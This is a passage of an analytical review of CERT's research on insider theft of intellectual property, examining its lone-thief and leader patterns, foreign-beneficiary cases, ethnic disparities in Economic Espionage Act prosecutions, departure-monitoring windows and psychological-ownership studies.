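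Seven of the eight rows are higher for leaders. Leaders may really do more of almost everything, but a prosecution for conspiracy may also produce a fuller record. Martin's trial, for example, drew on seven months of emails and had his recruit as a witness. If CERT counted a missing fact as a "no", as its percentages suggest, thinner files on lone thieves would have lowered nearly all their figures.

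In Moore and colleagues' table, Ambitious Leaders were more likely than Entitled Independents to steal from their own area of work (18 of 21, against 20 of 27) and to have helped develop what they took (62%, against 37%). Their conclusion states the reverse on both points. They also conclude that thieves almost always steal from their own area and have usually helped to develop what they take. "Usually" is too strong, because only 48% of all the insiders had helped to develop the material.

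Either gap could be due to chance, so the table does not prove the opposite claim. If leaders are more likely to have helped develop what they take, one reason may be that someone who helped create a product is especially well placed to start a company selling a similar one. Half of the leader cases involved plans of roughly that kind.

### What an employer can notice

Moore and colleagues expect employers to catch leaders earlier than lone thieves, because a leader may have to ask for more access, coordinate with other people and cover up what they are doing, any of which an employer could notice.

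The researchers report behavioural or technical warning signs in every leader case. One insider had a suspicious pattern of foreign travel over several years and logged in to company systems remotely while claiming to be on medical leave. But warning signs are much easier to find in the file of a convicted thief than among a company's whole staff. Plenty of honest employees travel, ask for interesting projects and talk to competitors about jobs. The paper does not estimate how many of them would look suspicious by the same standard, or report how many of the Entitled Independents showed warning signs.

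In the 2012 book, CERT was less hopeful about detecting either kind of theft before the copying starts. One successful detection in the book came after copying had begun. A company noticed that a contractor had emailed its intellectual property from his work account to a personal one, which a thief working alone could also have done. It investigated and found that he was working with a former employee to start a competing business.

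Monitoring people who are about to leave should catch some thefts of both types. Thirteen of the 21 leaders (62%) stole something within a month of resigning, and many thefts of both types involved unusually large downloads. In six leader cases (29%), an insider sent information or plans electronically from a company computer. But nine leaders had begun stealing more than a month before they left, so an employer would have to search further back for them. An alert like Hanley's, which covered the previous 30 days of email, could miss the start of those thefts.

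Some leaders exposed their thefts when they sought customers for a rival business. One insider took a backup tape from his computer on his last day and later demonstrated a slightly modified version of his former employer's product at a trade show. His former colleagues saw it and alerted the authorities. Discovery at that stage can limit the damage, but only after the rival has obtained the code.

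Camp's case shows that an employer can miss the signs of a conspiracy. She had asked to learn about another part of the business, ignored reminders of her confidentiality agreement and passed on company information for months. IDEXX found out only because she was tired one night and clicked on the wrong name in her address book. Her email describing her last package, meant for Martin, went to one of IDEXX's marketing executives. Dilworth, a federal prosecutor in Maine, thought the pair would probably have escaped detection otherwise, even though IDEXX had taken substantial steps to protect its secrets.

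If CERT is right that leaders are easier to catch, its collection of cases overstates how common they are. Leaders account for 21 of the 48 prosecuted cases (44%), but their share of all thefts, including undiscovered ones, would be smaller.

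## Thefts meant to benefit a foreign company or state

Twelve of CERT's 21 Ambitious Leader cases had a foreign beneficiary. Moore and colleagues classed every theft meant to help a foreign company or government as an Ambitious Leader case rather than an Entitled Independent one. Much of what CERT says about leaders therefore describes people who took their employer's work abroad. CERT's later figures suggest that about a third of such people acted mainly alone.

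### The 2009 and 2013 collections

CERT published two reports on foreign-beneficiary cases alone. Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues (2009), in *Spotlight On*, found ten such cases among the more than 300 then in CERT's database. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in an update of *Spotlight On*, found 29 among more than 700. Collins and colleagues counted only insiders who used information technology to steal intellectual property from a US organisation for a beneficiary based abroad. They left out thefts of classified or export-controlled information, so their collection offers little evidence about spies who take defence secrets.

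All ten insiders in the 2009 report were scientists or computer engineers. Four took software and six took product information such as designs and formulas. In the 2013 report, 21 of 29 insiders (72%) held such jobs, compared with 21% of insiders who stole for a domestic beneficiary. Of the 23 insiders in that report for whom CERT had the relevant data, 18 took material from outside their own jobs as well as from within them.

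The beneficiary was either an existing foreign organisation or a company that the insiders founded abroad. Six of the ten thefts in 2009 were for a new employer and four were for new businesses, two of which received money from a foreign government.

According to Moore and colleagues, the average foreign theft cost the victim more than four times as much as the average domestic one. They do not publish the underlying dollar figures. A few very large losses can dominate an average, and Collins and colleagues list two cases with estimated damage above $100 million. Engineers and salespeople also steal different things, so the gap may come from what the insiders stole rather than where they took it.

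Some of the estimates include harm that did not happen. In one 2009 case, customs officers stopped a software engineer about to leave the country on a one-way ticket with confidential documents in her luggage. Her employer estimated that their release would have cost it several hundred million dollars over three years. CERT doesn't say whether its average includes such figures.

### A paid consultant and a car engineer

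Two of the cases in the 2013 report show how different these thefts can be.

A senior research engineer at a manufacturing company accepted an invitation to lecture in the country where he was born. While he was there, a foreign company offered him work as a consultant. Over more than five years, it paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, which he sent by email and fax. He had the money sent to relatives to hide it. His employer found out by luck when it interviewed a former worker of the foreign company for a job. The engineer received probation and home detention, and the foreign company was fined more than $4 million. CERT puts the value of the secrets at over $45 million.

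The other insider was a product engineer at a car manufacturer. Nearly two years before leaving, the engineer downloaded design specifications and used them to look for work at competing firms. Eighteen months later, a foreign maker of car electronics offered the engineer a job. The engineer accepted, stayed at the car manufacturer for two more months, and copied thousands of documents to an external hard drive the night before leaving. Most of the documents were unrelated to the engineer's job, and CERT values them at more than $20 million. The engineer's resignation letter arrived two weeks after the engineer left. A year later, a direct competitor of the car manufacturer in the same foreign country hired the engineer. The engineer was arrested on returning to the United States and sentenced to more than five years in prison.

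Both thefts would be Ambitious Leader cases under the rule CERT used in 2011, although the consultant had received foreign payments for five years and the car engineer had only applied for jobs.

### What CERT counts as recruitment

Moore and colleagues found that all 12 foreign cases fit the leader model, but they count a wish to help a foreign country as implicit recruitment. Under that definition, all 12 cases would fit the model even if every insider had acted alone.

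Some insiders who stole for a foreign beneficiary very probably had no colleague helping them. At least 12 of the leader cases involved a single insider, and only nine leader cases were domestic, so at least three of those single insiders were stealing for a foreign beneficiary. The real number is likely to be higher, because five of the ten cases in the 2009 report had an accomplice inside the organisation. If the proportion was the same in 2011, six of the 12 foreign cases had none.

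These people may still have had a recruiter outside, but Moore and colleagues don't say how many of the foreign cases involved one.

By 2013 CERT had changed its approach without remarking on it. Collins and colleagues sorted the 29 cases by whether the foreign organisation had influenced the theft:

| | Cases | How CERT classed them |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign organisation made contact first and supplied money or technical means | 6 | All leaders |
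| The two were in touch, but it is unclear who began it | 12 | All leaders |
| The insider made the approach and had no apparent help | 11 | 9 Entitled Independents |

A chart in the same report shows ten Entitled Independents, but the text gives nine. On either count, Entitled Independents account for about a third of foreign thefts, whereas two years earlier they accounted for none.

The 2013 rule still makes cases more likely to be classed as Ambitious Leaders, because CERT counted unclear cases as externally influenced if there had been some communication. An employee who had only discussed a job with a foreign firm might be counted as externally influenced. Foreign organisations clearly drove six of the 29 thefts, and could have driven as many as 18.

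The lone thieves in this collection appear to have concealed their thefts much more often than the Entitled Independents of 2011, only 22% of whom used explicit deception. In 2013, 27 of the 29 insiders tried to conceal what they did, including at least seven Entitled Independents even if both exceptions were in that class. Collins and colleagues used a broader measure, which included deleting files, but the gap is large. People who take stolen work abroad may expect more trouble if they are caught, whether or not they have a leader.

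### Three situations under one label

CERT's Ambitious Leader category covers three kinds of insider who should look different to an employer: those who lead colleagues, those who take direction from someone outside the company, and those who act alone in the hope that a foreign sponsor will reward them.

| | Planning | Accomplices | Possible warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with colleagues | Dividing up the work, often founding a company | Colleagues, any of whom might talk | A company registration, or several people copying related files |
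| Insider directed from outside | Repeated deliveries, perhaps for years, with no need to resign | A contact abroad and nobody at work | Regular trips, unexplained income, or messages to one rival |
| Lone insider hoping for a reward | Collecting material to offer an employer or investor | None | Bulk copying outside his own job, or a job offer he keeps quiet about |

The 2009 report supports the first row quite well. In all four thefts meant to start a business, the main insider had another insider as an accomplice. In one, an engineer at a car parts manufacturer copied hundreds of files to CDs. His wife, who had resigned as the company's vice president of sales, passed the information to a foreign manufacturer. A third employee helped her set up a new company, and the three expected commissions on the foreign manufacturer's sales.

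Like the consultant, a research and development associate stole under direction from outside. The associate made more than 15 trips to deliver files on storage devices to a foreign competitor in exchange for cash. Suspicion arose when the competitor's technology improved too quickly. Neither insider had to resign to profit, so an alert triggered by resignations would have missed years of theft.

That alert would work better against someone like the researcher in another 2009 case, who agreed to join a foreign competitor two months before he left. In those two months he downloaded more than ten times as many documents from the company's database as the next heaviest user. His employer looked into the downloads only after he announced where he was going.

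An insider who copies files in the hope of a reward may later find a sponsor, who then asks for more. Until then, investigators have no payments or instructions to find, which makes it hard to prove whom he meant to benefit, as the outcome of the espionage counts against Linwei Ding suggests.

### Loyalty to a country or a better job

Moore and colleagues attribute the foreign cases to the insiders' loyalty to their native country, which they write "trumped" loyalty to the employer. They add that the insiders wanted to bring value to that country and sometimes to move there, but they offer no interviews or statements from the insiders to support this explanation. The 2009 and 2013 reports state more cautiously that such insiders may feel a duty to the country they came from.

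The best evidence for loyalty is that 22 of the 29 insiders in 2013 meant to benefit an organisation in the country of their birth. The share was higher where the foreign organisation had some involvement (16 of 18) than where the insider acted on his own initiative (5 of 11). By the exact test used for the two classes of thief, chance alone would produce a gap at least that unusual about 3% of the time. (The two groups add up to 21, one short of CERT's total.)

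Loyalty would explain that pattern, but so would the way recruiters work. A foreign company looking for a source can most easily approach people who speak its language and visit its country, as the consultant did. Someone who emigrated and now wants to go home will also look for a job there, whatever he thinks of its government. If he takes his employer's files with him, he is doing what many Entitled Independents do when they leave for a job nearby.

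Ordinary business advantage explains the individual cases better. Spooner and colleagues report it as the motive in all ten of their cases, and Collins and colleagues in nearly all of their 29. The label by itself proves little, because the chapter of CERT's 2012 book published by InformIT also applies it to taking material to a foreign government. But in every case the two reports describe, the insider stood to gain something, such as a job, a company, commissions or cash, so none of them gave secrets to his native country for nothing.

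In 2009, Moore and colleagues found no signs of dissatisfaction among insiders who stole to benefit a foreign company or state, which would fit people motivated by a cause rather than by unhappiness at work. The 2013 report weakens this interpretation because it describes the associate who sold files for cash as disgruntled.

Loyalty could still have been a secondary motive. An engineer who wants a better job might choose an employer in his native country out of affection for it, and CERT could not tell from its files whether he went for that reason or for the salary. A case in which the two motives conflicted, such as an insider turning down a higher-paying offer elsewhere, would be more informative, but CERT describes none.

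Even if loyalty mattered in all 22 cases, a person's country of birth would be a very poor guide to whether they will steal. CERT found those 22 people in a collection of cases that goes back to 1996, and American companies have employed a great many foreign-born engineers over that period.

### Who gets prosecuted

CERT's figures also depend on whom the US government chooses to charge, and researchers have found large ethnic differences in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act.

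Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, examined 190 cases with 276 defendants. He worked with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, and inferred ethnicity from defendants' names. People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and have been the majority since 2009. Kim accepts that the growth of China as a trading partner and rival may explain some of this increase.

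Among defendants with Asian names, 26% were never convicted or were convicted only of offences such as making false statements to investigators, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Kim calls defendants with these outcomes possibly innocent, though he notes that prosecutors can drop charges for other reasons, such as losing the right to use key evidence. Convicted defendants of Chinese descent received an average of 27 months in prison, compared with 12 months for those with Western names, but Kim could not control for the value of what they stole.

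A higher rate of failed cases could mean that prosecutors charge one group on weaker evidence. Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, tested this idea on 253 cases. In their model, a prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and loses *t*, between 0 and 1, for each prosecution, so charging a suspect is worthwhile only if the probability of guilt is at least *t*. Potential thieves respond to the risk of prosecution, and in equilibrium the conviction rate for each group equals the *t* that prosecutors apply to it. A lower conviction rate for one group then means prosecutors are more willing to charge its members, which Fang and Li define as prejudice.

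Among defendants whose cases had closed, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30%) were acquitted or had their cases dismissed, compared with 39 of the other 215 (18%). Taken at face value, these rates put *t* at about 0.70 for defendants with Chinese names and 0.82 for the others.

The test has a well-known weakness, which Fang and Li discuss. Even if prosecutors apply the same threshold to everyone, a group with more open-and-shut cases will have a higher average conviction rate. Fang and Li therefore repeated the analysis on arguably borderline cases and got similar results. Another possible explanation is that thefts with a foreign beneficiary are harder to prove, because witnesses and documents may be abroad.

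The comparison also depends on how fugitives are counted. Of the 33 defendants who had fled, 24 had Chinese names. If all 33 were counted as guilty, the gap would shrink to 24% against 17%. That assumption is extreme, and Fang and Li give the counterexample of a former Texas Instruments employee who stayed in China for years after her indictment, then stood trial in the United States, where the jury acquitted her on every count.

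In the study's cases alleged to benefit China, 46 of the 183 defendants (25%) did not have Chinese names, so loyalty to a native country, a motive CERT describes, is unlikely for most of those 46. When prosecutors announced a theft from a listed company, its share price also reacted much less if the defendant was of Chinese descent. This is hard to reconcile with CERT's claim that foreign thefts do four times the damage, unless investors already knew of the loss or doubted the charges.

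These disparities probably affected CERT's collections, which draw on Justice Department press releases as well as court documents and news reports. Kim found that the department issued a press release for 83% of defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names. A sample drawn from press releases will therefore overrepresent defendants with Chinese names.

CERT also counted some cases as thefts although no court had found that a theft occurred. In one of the ten cases in the 2009 report, prosecutors dropped charges against two research fellows because they could not show that the information was proprietary. Another case involved engineers at a telecommunications company who founded a start-up and sought a foreign partner. It closely resembles a New Jersey case that Fang and Li describe, in which one defendant jumped bail in 2004 and prosecutors dropped the charges against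 the other two a year later. Collins and colleagues still presented the engineers' case as a theft in 2013, and listed the accomplice's status as unknown.

The government gave its fullest reply in February 2022, when it ended the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme begun in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. In a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Matthew Olsen (2022), then head of the department's National Security Division, said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven its actions. He said that the threat from the Chinese government was real and growing, and that the department was targeting that government and its agents, not people of Chinese descent. But he conceded that grouping cases under the initiative's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China. He did not address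 the conviction rates that Kim, Fang and Li had published five months earlier.

Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*, told a House committee on behalf of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice that the threat of espionage is serious and legitimate. He objects to treating ethnicity as a sign of disloyalty. He considers this unjust, and also ineffective because it uses up investigators' time and drives away scientists.

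The dispute has since revived. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said in June 2026 that the United States was in "an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). He added that most of the new investigations had not yet led to charges. If they do, collections of cases built from prosecutions will include more thefts meant to benefit foreign companies or states, whether or not such thefts have become more common.

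## Later case collections that support or challenge the two patterns

Most of what case files have taught researchers about insider theft comes from CERT. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, attributes the majority of work on real incidents to CERT and the US Secret Service. A later collection that supports CERT's two patterns may therefore contain many of the same cases. Collections built without CERT are a better check, but researchers have not sorted the cases in them into Entitled Independents and Ambitious Leaders.

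### How the material left the building

For their 2011 technical study, Hanley and colleagues selected 50 of the 64 intellectual property thefts then in CERT's database, choosing those that would probably have left traces on a computer or network. They recorded what each insider took and how. Insiders used work email in 15 cases, removable media such as CDs and memory sticks in 15, and remote access to the employer's network in 14. Seven of the 15 who used email also used another channel. Only four cases involved physical removal, such as carrying out printed documents, but this selection would have excluded most such thefts.

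Many of the remote thefts happened just before the insider resigned or soon after he accepted a job with a competitor. This timing fits CERT's account of both patterns, although Hanley and colleagues do not say how many of the thefts followed it.

The later study reports that its data support the models at several points. This support is weak because the samples overlap. If the 48 cases behind the models came from the same 64 cases, at least 34 were in both samples, so similar findings about the thieves' jobs and sex would be unsurprising.

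The study does offer better evidence of entitlement than CERT's original proxies. Insiders took source code in ten cases, and Hanley and colleagues report that they often claimed to own the code they had written. People facing prosecution have an obvious reason to claim this, but in one case two contract developers did so before they stole anything. They told their former client that certain programs were theirs and asked it to stop using them. The client kept using the programs, and the developers downloaded the source code through remote access that the client had failed to disable. The two developers fit neither pattern neatly, since both felt entitled and they acted together, apparently without a leader.

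Two other insiders got what they needed without recruiting anyone. One man asked his superiors for confidential data on product costs two months before he accepted a job with a competitor. Another persuaded a coworker to copy files to an external drive, supposedly to free up disk space.

Hanley and colleagues found clear evidence of concealment in only six of the 50 cases, but nearly all the insiders in CERT's 2013 collection of foreign thefts had tried to conceal their thefts. A gap this large suggests that the figures depend heavily on what analysts count as concealment. CERT's description of the Entitled Independent as someone who seldom hides the theft may therefore partly reflect a narrow definition of concealment.

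### An even split and very uneven losses

In its 2012 book, CERT put the split between the two models at "just about 50/50", but that figure depends on how cases are sorted. Under the rule CERT used in 2013, about four of the 12 foreign thefts in the 2011 sample might count as the work of Entitled Independents. That would change the split from 27 Entitled Independents and 21 Ambitious Leaders to 31 and 17. The 50/50 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the odds that an employer's next thief will have accomplices.

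CERT still had no thefts by system administrators, though it had a few by other IT staff. This is surprising because an administrator who can open every file would seem to need no help to steal. Administrators may steal without being detected, or they may rarely steal because they have less use for what they could take. An engineer can use a stolen design in his next job, but an administrator would probably have to find a buyer.

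The book also reports a median actual loss of $337,000 and a mean of about $13.5 million. For potential losses, the median was $950,000 and the mean about $109 million. CERT attributes the gaps to a few extremely costly cases, so the mean can be a misleading guide to a typical loss.

The highest actual losses that CERT lists are $100 million, $40 million, $6 million and $1.5 million. If these are the four largest, every other loss was at most $1.5 million, and a mean of $13.5 million implies only about 11 cases. The two largest would then make up about 94% of the total. CERT's earlier finding that foreign thefts cost four times as much as domestic ones on average could easily depend on one or two cases. CERT has few examples of the rare, very costly thefts that mainly worry an AI developer.

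### Reviewing what departing staff have done

CERT advises employers to look closely at the computer activity of people who are about to leave. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to estimate how far back an employer would need to look.

Under this method, employees agree when hired that the company owns the intellectual property and may review their activity. The company logs everyone's activity, but its staff cannot examine all the logs closely. When an employee resigns or the company decides to dismiss him, human resources tells the IT staff, who search his recent logs and keep reviewing his activity until he leaves. They report anything suspicious to the managers responsible for the data, who help plan a response, and the company can confront him at his exit interview.

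Of the 93 intellectual property thefts then in CERT's database, the researchers could use only 26. The others lacked exact dates or the right sequence of events. For each usable case, they counted the days between the last known theft and the insider's departure. They then fitted a curve, the geometric distribution, to the results. Under this curve, the share of last thefts that fall within *d* days of departure is

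1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*, where *p* = 0.02049.

This gives 46% for a 30-day window and 71% for a 60-day window. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations from the curve and concluded that a 60-day review would cover about 70% of last thefts.

The curve fits the data poorly. If the gaps between theft and departure followed it, a mismatch as large as the one the researchers found would occur less than 2% of the time. They acknowledge this, but argue that the curve is a better guide than 26 raw cases and that it errs towards a longer window. They may be right about the direction of the error, because more than half of the 48 insiders in CERT's earlier sample stole something within 30 days of leaving. But even if the researchers had directly observed a share of about 70% in 26 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 84%.

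The study's abstract overstates the analysis when it says that a 60-day review can catch about 70% of thieves. The 70% refers to thefts that happen within the 60-day window, and an analyst would still have to recognise them. The researchers left the question of how to tell theft from ordinary work to future research, and they knew of no employer that had tried the method.

Their sample also excludes insiders whose employers caught them before they left and those who stole only after leaving. Like Hanley's alert, the method would miss a paid informant who has no plans to resign. It would also miss a researcher who memorises a training method, because memorising leaves nothing unusual in the logs.

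The window should work better against Entitled Independents than against some Ambitious Leaders. The researchers assume that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves, which is reasonable for someone who needs a new job before he can use the files. But an insider who has been supplying a competitor for two years may not be caught until his last delivery, when the competitor already has everything else.

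### The disgruntled thief and the Machiavellian leader

In *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), the psychologists Shaw and Stock describe two types of thief much like CERT's. The "entitled disgruntled thief" takes material he feels he has a right to, usually shortly before leaving. The "Machiavellian leader" plans further ahead and recruits colleagues or works with an outside company. Shaw and Stock drew both types from CERT's models, which Shaw had helped to write, so the types are not independent evidence for CERT's patterns.

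Shaw and Stock overstate CERT's evidence in places. They write that about 60% of the lone thieves had both helped to develop what they took and signed IP agreements. In CERT's figures, 60% had done at least one of these things, and only 37% had helped to develop the material. Shaw and Stock also say that the "vast majority" of thieves had signed agreements, but CERT recorded this for 21 of 48. They include disgruntlement in their name for the lone thief pattern, but CERT found signs of it in only a third of those cases.

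Shaw and Stock mainly add a difference in temperament, describing the leader as cool and calculating and the lone thief as emotional and impulsive. The lone thief shows his discontent before he leaves, while the leader may not, so the colleagues he tries to recruit may be the best source of warning. CERT expected leaders to be easier to catch because of their preparations. Both views could be right, since a leader can hide his mood and still leave a trail of messages to a competitor. But Shaw and Stock give no figures for temperament, and they acknowledge that no controlled study has compared thieves with people who have similar traits and never steal.

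They do draw on cases from their own practice, some of which never reached the police. In one, an employee who had received a poor review and lost his job took financial processes and client information to his next employer. His old firm won a civil injunction, so CERT's collection of criminal cases would not have included him. In another, a former professor hired several of his graduate students to help him build an online trading system for a company. Members of the group later claimed ownership of the work, refused to hand over code and sabotaged the system. A team can evidently share a sense of entitlement, and a leader may bring his recruits with him when he is hired.

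### Many routes to theft

Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024), in *The prince of insiders*, collected 86 court cases independently of CERT. They found the cases through news reports and the US Justice Department's website, then looked for court documents. Almost all the cases were American, and 74 of the 86 dated from 2004 to 2018. Like CERT's collection, theirs leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or took to court.

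The researchers read the documents and listed about 40 behaviours and events, such as approaching a competitor, travelling overseas or downloading data. They used behaviour sequence analysis, which counts how often one item directly follows another and compares that count with the number expected by chance. Each pair has a score, called a standardised residual, which is large and positive when the pair occurred much more often than expected.

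Whitty and colleagues conclude that insiders follow many different paths to theft. Insiders approached a competitor directly before gaining unauthorised access to data in six instances and directly after it in four. Some seem to have looked for a buyer or employer before they had the data, and others afterwards. Overseas travel also came both before and after approaches to competitors.

The individual links rest on very few observations. Concealing a conflict of interest directly followed an approach to a competitor only three times, yet the link has a residual of 4.78, well above the researchers' threshold of three. Under the usual formula (the observed count minus the expected count, divided by the square root of the expected count), this residual implies that about 0.3 such pairs would be expected by chance. Forty behaviours make 1,600 possible ordered pairs, so a few links this strong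 could appear by chance. Two of the links the researchers describe have residuals of 2.25 and 1.92, which are below their threshold.

The analysis also covers only pairs of events. If downloading often leads to travel and travel often leads to a presentation, it does not follow that anyone did all three in that order. Whitty and colleagues warn about this but still describe longer pathways.

Whitty and colleagues' result is compatible with CERT's two patterns, because a sample that mixed people who take files to a new job with people who supply a foreign competitor would contain several routes. However, they did not separate lone thieves from groups, so their diagram cannot show whether each type has its own typical route.

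Whitty and colleagues also found that many insiders stayed in their jobs after the first theft and continued to steal. They say this contradicts earlier research, including CERT's, in which the thief leaves abruptly. It contradicts CERT's research only partly, because nine of CERT's 21 Ambitious Leaders had begun stealing more than a month before they left. But the finding is evidence against treating resignation as the main warning sign.

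The researchers also identify a group of insiders who joined an organisation in order to steal from it. Both of CERT's models begin with an employee who wants to contribute and only later turns to theft. Someone who arrives planning to steal was never loyal and need not feel entitled, and an employer's best chance to stop them may be before hiring them. The researchers do not say how many of the 86 insiders joined in order to steal, or how many stayed and kept stealing.

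Whitty and colleagues' sample is broader than CERT's, which complicates any comparison. They describe only one case in detail, in which a contractor at a medical facility photographed the personal records of military personnel. His accomplices used the records to take money from bank accounts and benefit payments. CERT would class this as fraud, because the thieves wanted the data for identity theft. They present photography and the search for buyers as important features of intellectual property theft. If the sample contains many cases like this one, both may be less common among people who steal designs or source code than in the sample as a whole.

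### Are the thieves unusually manipulative?

Whitty and colleagues also report that the thieves scored high on Machiavellianism, a personality trait that combines cynicism, charm, planning and a willingness to manipulate people. The thieves averaged 3.82, compared with a norm of 3.35 for the general population.

The researchers collected quotations from the court documents and had ChatGPT-4 use them to rate each person on the items of a standard personality questionnaire. None of the thieves took a personality test. The researchers found no usable quotations in 53 of the 86 cases and dropped another four, which left 29 people.

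The gap of 0.47 is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.56, so the standard error of the average is 0.56/√29, or about 0.10, and the gap is about four and a half times that. But this calculation assumes that the thieves' average and the norm measure the same thing. The norm comes from people who answered the questionnaire about themselves, whereas a language model rated the thieves from a few remarks.

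Those remarks are also a skewed sample of what the thieves said, because prosecutors quote a defendant when his words help to prove that he schemed or lied. The researchers also gave the model each insider's name and the context, which identified the speaker as a thief and could have influenced the ratings. If these two factors raised the ratings by half a point, they would account for the whole difference. The researchers could have checked this by having the model rate quotations from acquitted defendants in the same way.

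Even if the score is accurate, it would be of little use for screening staff, because by the questionnaire's norms about a quarter of the general population would score above the thieves' average.

Whitty and colleagues conclude that the thieves came across as charming rather than disgruntled. However, their personality analysis covered only Machiavellianism, and a manipulative employee can also be unhappy at work. They say they did not examine the life and job stresses that earlier studies had considered. The Machiavellianism scores also do not support Shaw and Stock's description of leaders as Machiavellian, because the researchers did not check whether leaders scored higher than people who stole alone.

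### How often one person stands accused

Some collections have little detail on behaviour but give the number of people accused, which allows a rough check on how common lone theft is. *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets* (Searle, 2012) covers 147 defendants in 95 US prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2008. At least 76% of the defendants were insiders. *Spies without borders* (Knickmeier, 2019) covers 1,085 suspects in 713 German case files from 2008 to 2016.

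Searle's 95 cases involved 147 defendants. Each case had at least one defendant, so the other 52 could have been spread over at most 52 cases, which leaves at least 43 cases with a single defendant. The table includes figures calculated the same way for Knickmeier's files and for the US prosecutions that Kim counted.

| Collection | Cases | People accused | Cases with one person accused |
|---|---|---|---|
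| Searle, United States | 95 | 147 | At least 43 (45%) |
| Kim, United States | 190 | 276 | At least 104 (55%) |
| Knickmeier, Germany | 713 | 1,085 | At least 341 (48%) |

The true shares of cases with a single defendant are probably higher, because each case with three or more defendants leaves fewer for the other cases, so more of those must have had only one. But a sole defendant did not necessarily act alone. Prosecutors may have been unable to reach a contact abroad or chosen not to charge a colleague who cooperated. The defendants also included some outsiders.

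The agreement between the countries is still informative because the German cases were selected very differently. Prosecutors brought public charges in only 39 of 1,111 decisions and dismissed more than half of the proceedings. The files therefore include many minor or doubtful accusations that would never have entered CERT's collection. They also leave out cases of espionage for foreign states, which are classified in Germany.

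Knickmeier's data also support CERT's finding that people expose more thefts than security software does. In cases that led to a judgment or other penalty, business contacts such as customers were the most common source of discovery (23%), followed by employees (14%). Routine inspection of data and computer logs accounted for 5%.

More recent counts do little to support or challenge the two patterns. Plaintiffs filed a record 1,500 federal trade secret cases in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says*. Not all of these involve insiders, but samples of 48 or 86 cases are small by comparison. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) covers nearly three decades of criminal cases and focuses on how hard it is to prove the elements that distinguish economic espionage from ordinary trade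 secret theft.

### Which features recur

Acting alone is the best-supported feature of the Entitled Independent, since single defendants are common in both countries. The link with changing jobs also has some outside support. Knickmeier classed 23% of offenders as both internal and external, a group that included people who copied data as employees and used or disclosed it after they left. Entitlement has less support. Outside CERT's own files, Shaw and Stock describe a few cases and cite a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, in which one of employees' main justifications for taking data was that they had been instrumental in creating it. This is evidence independent of CERT that some people who take data feel entitled to it, but no independent case collection measures how often thieves feel this way.

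For the Ambitious Leader pattern, other collections confirm that recruitment happens. Whitty and colleagues recorded some insiders who recruited accomplices and others whom a rival company approached. Knickmeier describes an engineer at the Austrian subsidiary of AMSC, an American company, who passed source code to the Chinese firm Sinovel for a large payment and a new job. He was also disgruntled, which does not fit CERT's view that dissatisfaction matters little in such cases.

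The evidence for the contrasts between the two patterns comes only from how CERT sorted its cases. No other collection compares how long lone thieves and leaders plan, how much they lie or how content they are at work. None tests whether dividing access makes thieves recruit accomplices, the part of CERT's account that matters most to a company trying to protect model weights.

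## Surveys and experiments on ownership, leaving and commitment

CERT's diagrams rest on claims about ordinary psychology, for example that people come to feel they own what they work on. If the claims are right, the same effects should appear in employees who have never been prosecuted. Researchers have found good evidence that work produces a feeling of ownership, but much less evidence that this feeling leads people to steal.

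### Why people feel that an employer's work is theirs

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. The management scholars Pierce, Dirks and Kostova developed the theory for workplaces in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*. According to *Psychological Ownership: Effects and Applications*, they traced the desire to own things to the needs to feel capable, to have an identity and to belong. People come to feel that they own something by controlling it, knowing it closely and investing themselves in it.

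A programmer who has looked after a payment system for five years may decide what gets changed, know its quirks and have given up weekends to fix it. She may feel that the system is hers even if someone else wrote every line.

Employees can come to feel that they own work they know well or control, which supports CERT's case in one way. Only 37% of its Entitled Independents had helped to develop what they took, but 74% took material from their own area of work, which they would often have known well or controlled. CERT may therefore have undercounted the thieves who felt that the work was theirs. However, almost every experienced employee knows or controls something at work, so this feeling can't explain why only a few people steal.

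A meta-analysis of 141 studies, *Psychological Ownership: A Meta-Analysis and Comparison of Multiple Forms of Attachment in the Workplace*, linked all three sources to felt ownership. Felt ownership was also associated with better performance and with territorial behaviour, or guarding something against colleagues. These findings broadly fit CERT's loops R1 and R2, in which contributing to work and feeling entitled to it strengthen each other.

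The meta-analysis also linked employees' sense of ownership to fair treatment, trust and support from the employer. This fits CERT's model less well, because a refused raise should then weaken an employee's sense of ownership, unless he stays attached to his code after he stops caring about the company.

### From ownership to taking

Research on knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding something a colleague has asked for, gives some support to that possibility. *Why and when do people hide knowledge?* analysed 190 cases and found more hiding among people who felt that their knowledge belonged to them. Territoriality accounted for the link, but only among people who felt little ownership of the organisation. An engineer who feels that both the code and the company are his has less reason to keep the code from anyone. CERT's diagrams do not separate these two feelings, and the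 risky combination may be a strong attachment to the work and a weak one to the employer.

In a sample of 190, a simple correlation of about 0.14 is enough to reach statistical significance but would account for only 2% of the variation in hiding. A significant result from a sample this size could therefore reflect a link too weak to help an employer judge any individual.

Findings in the wider literature are similar. Škerlavaj, Černe and Batistič (2023), in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, pooled 131 studies with 47,348 participants. They describe territoriality as one of the strongest known predictors of knowledge hiding, and their results generally supported the links earlier researchers had proposed. They also found that knowledge hiding was associated with deviant behaviour at work.

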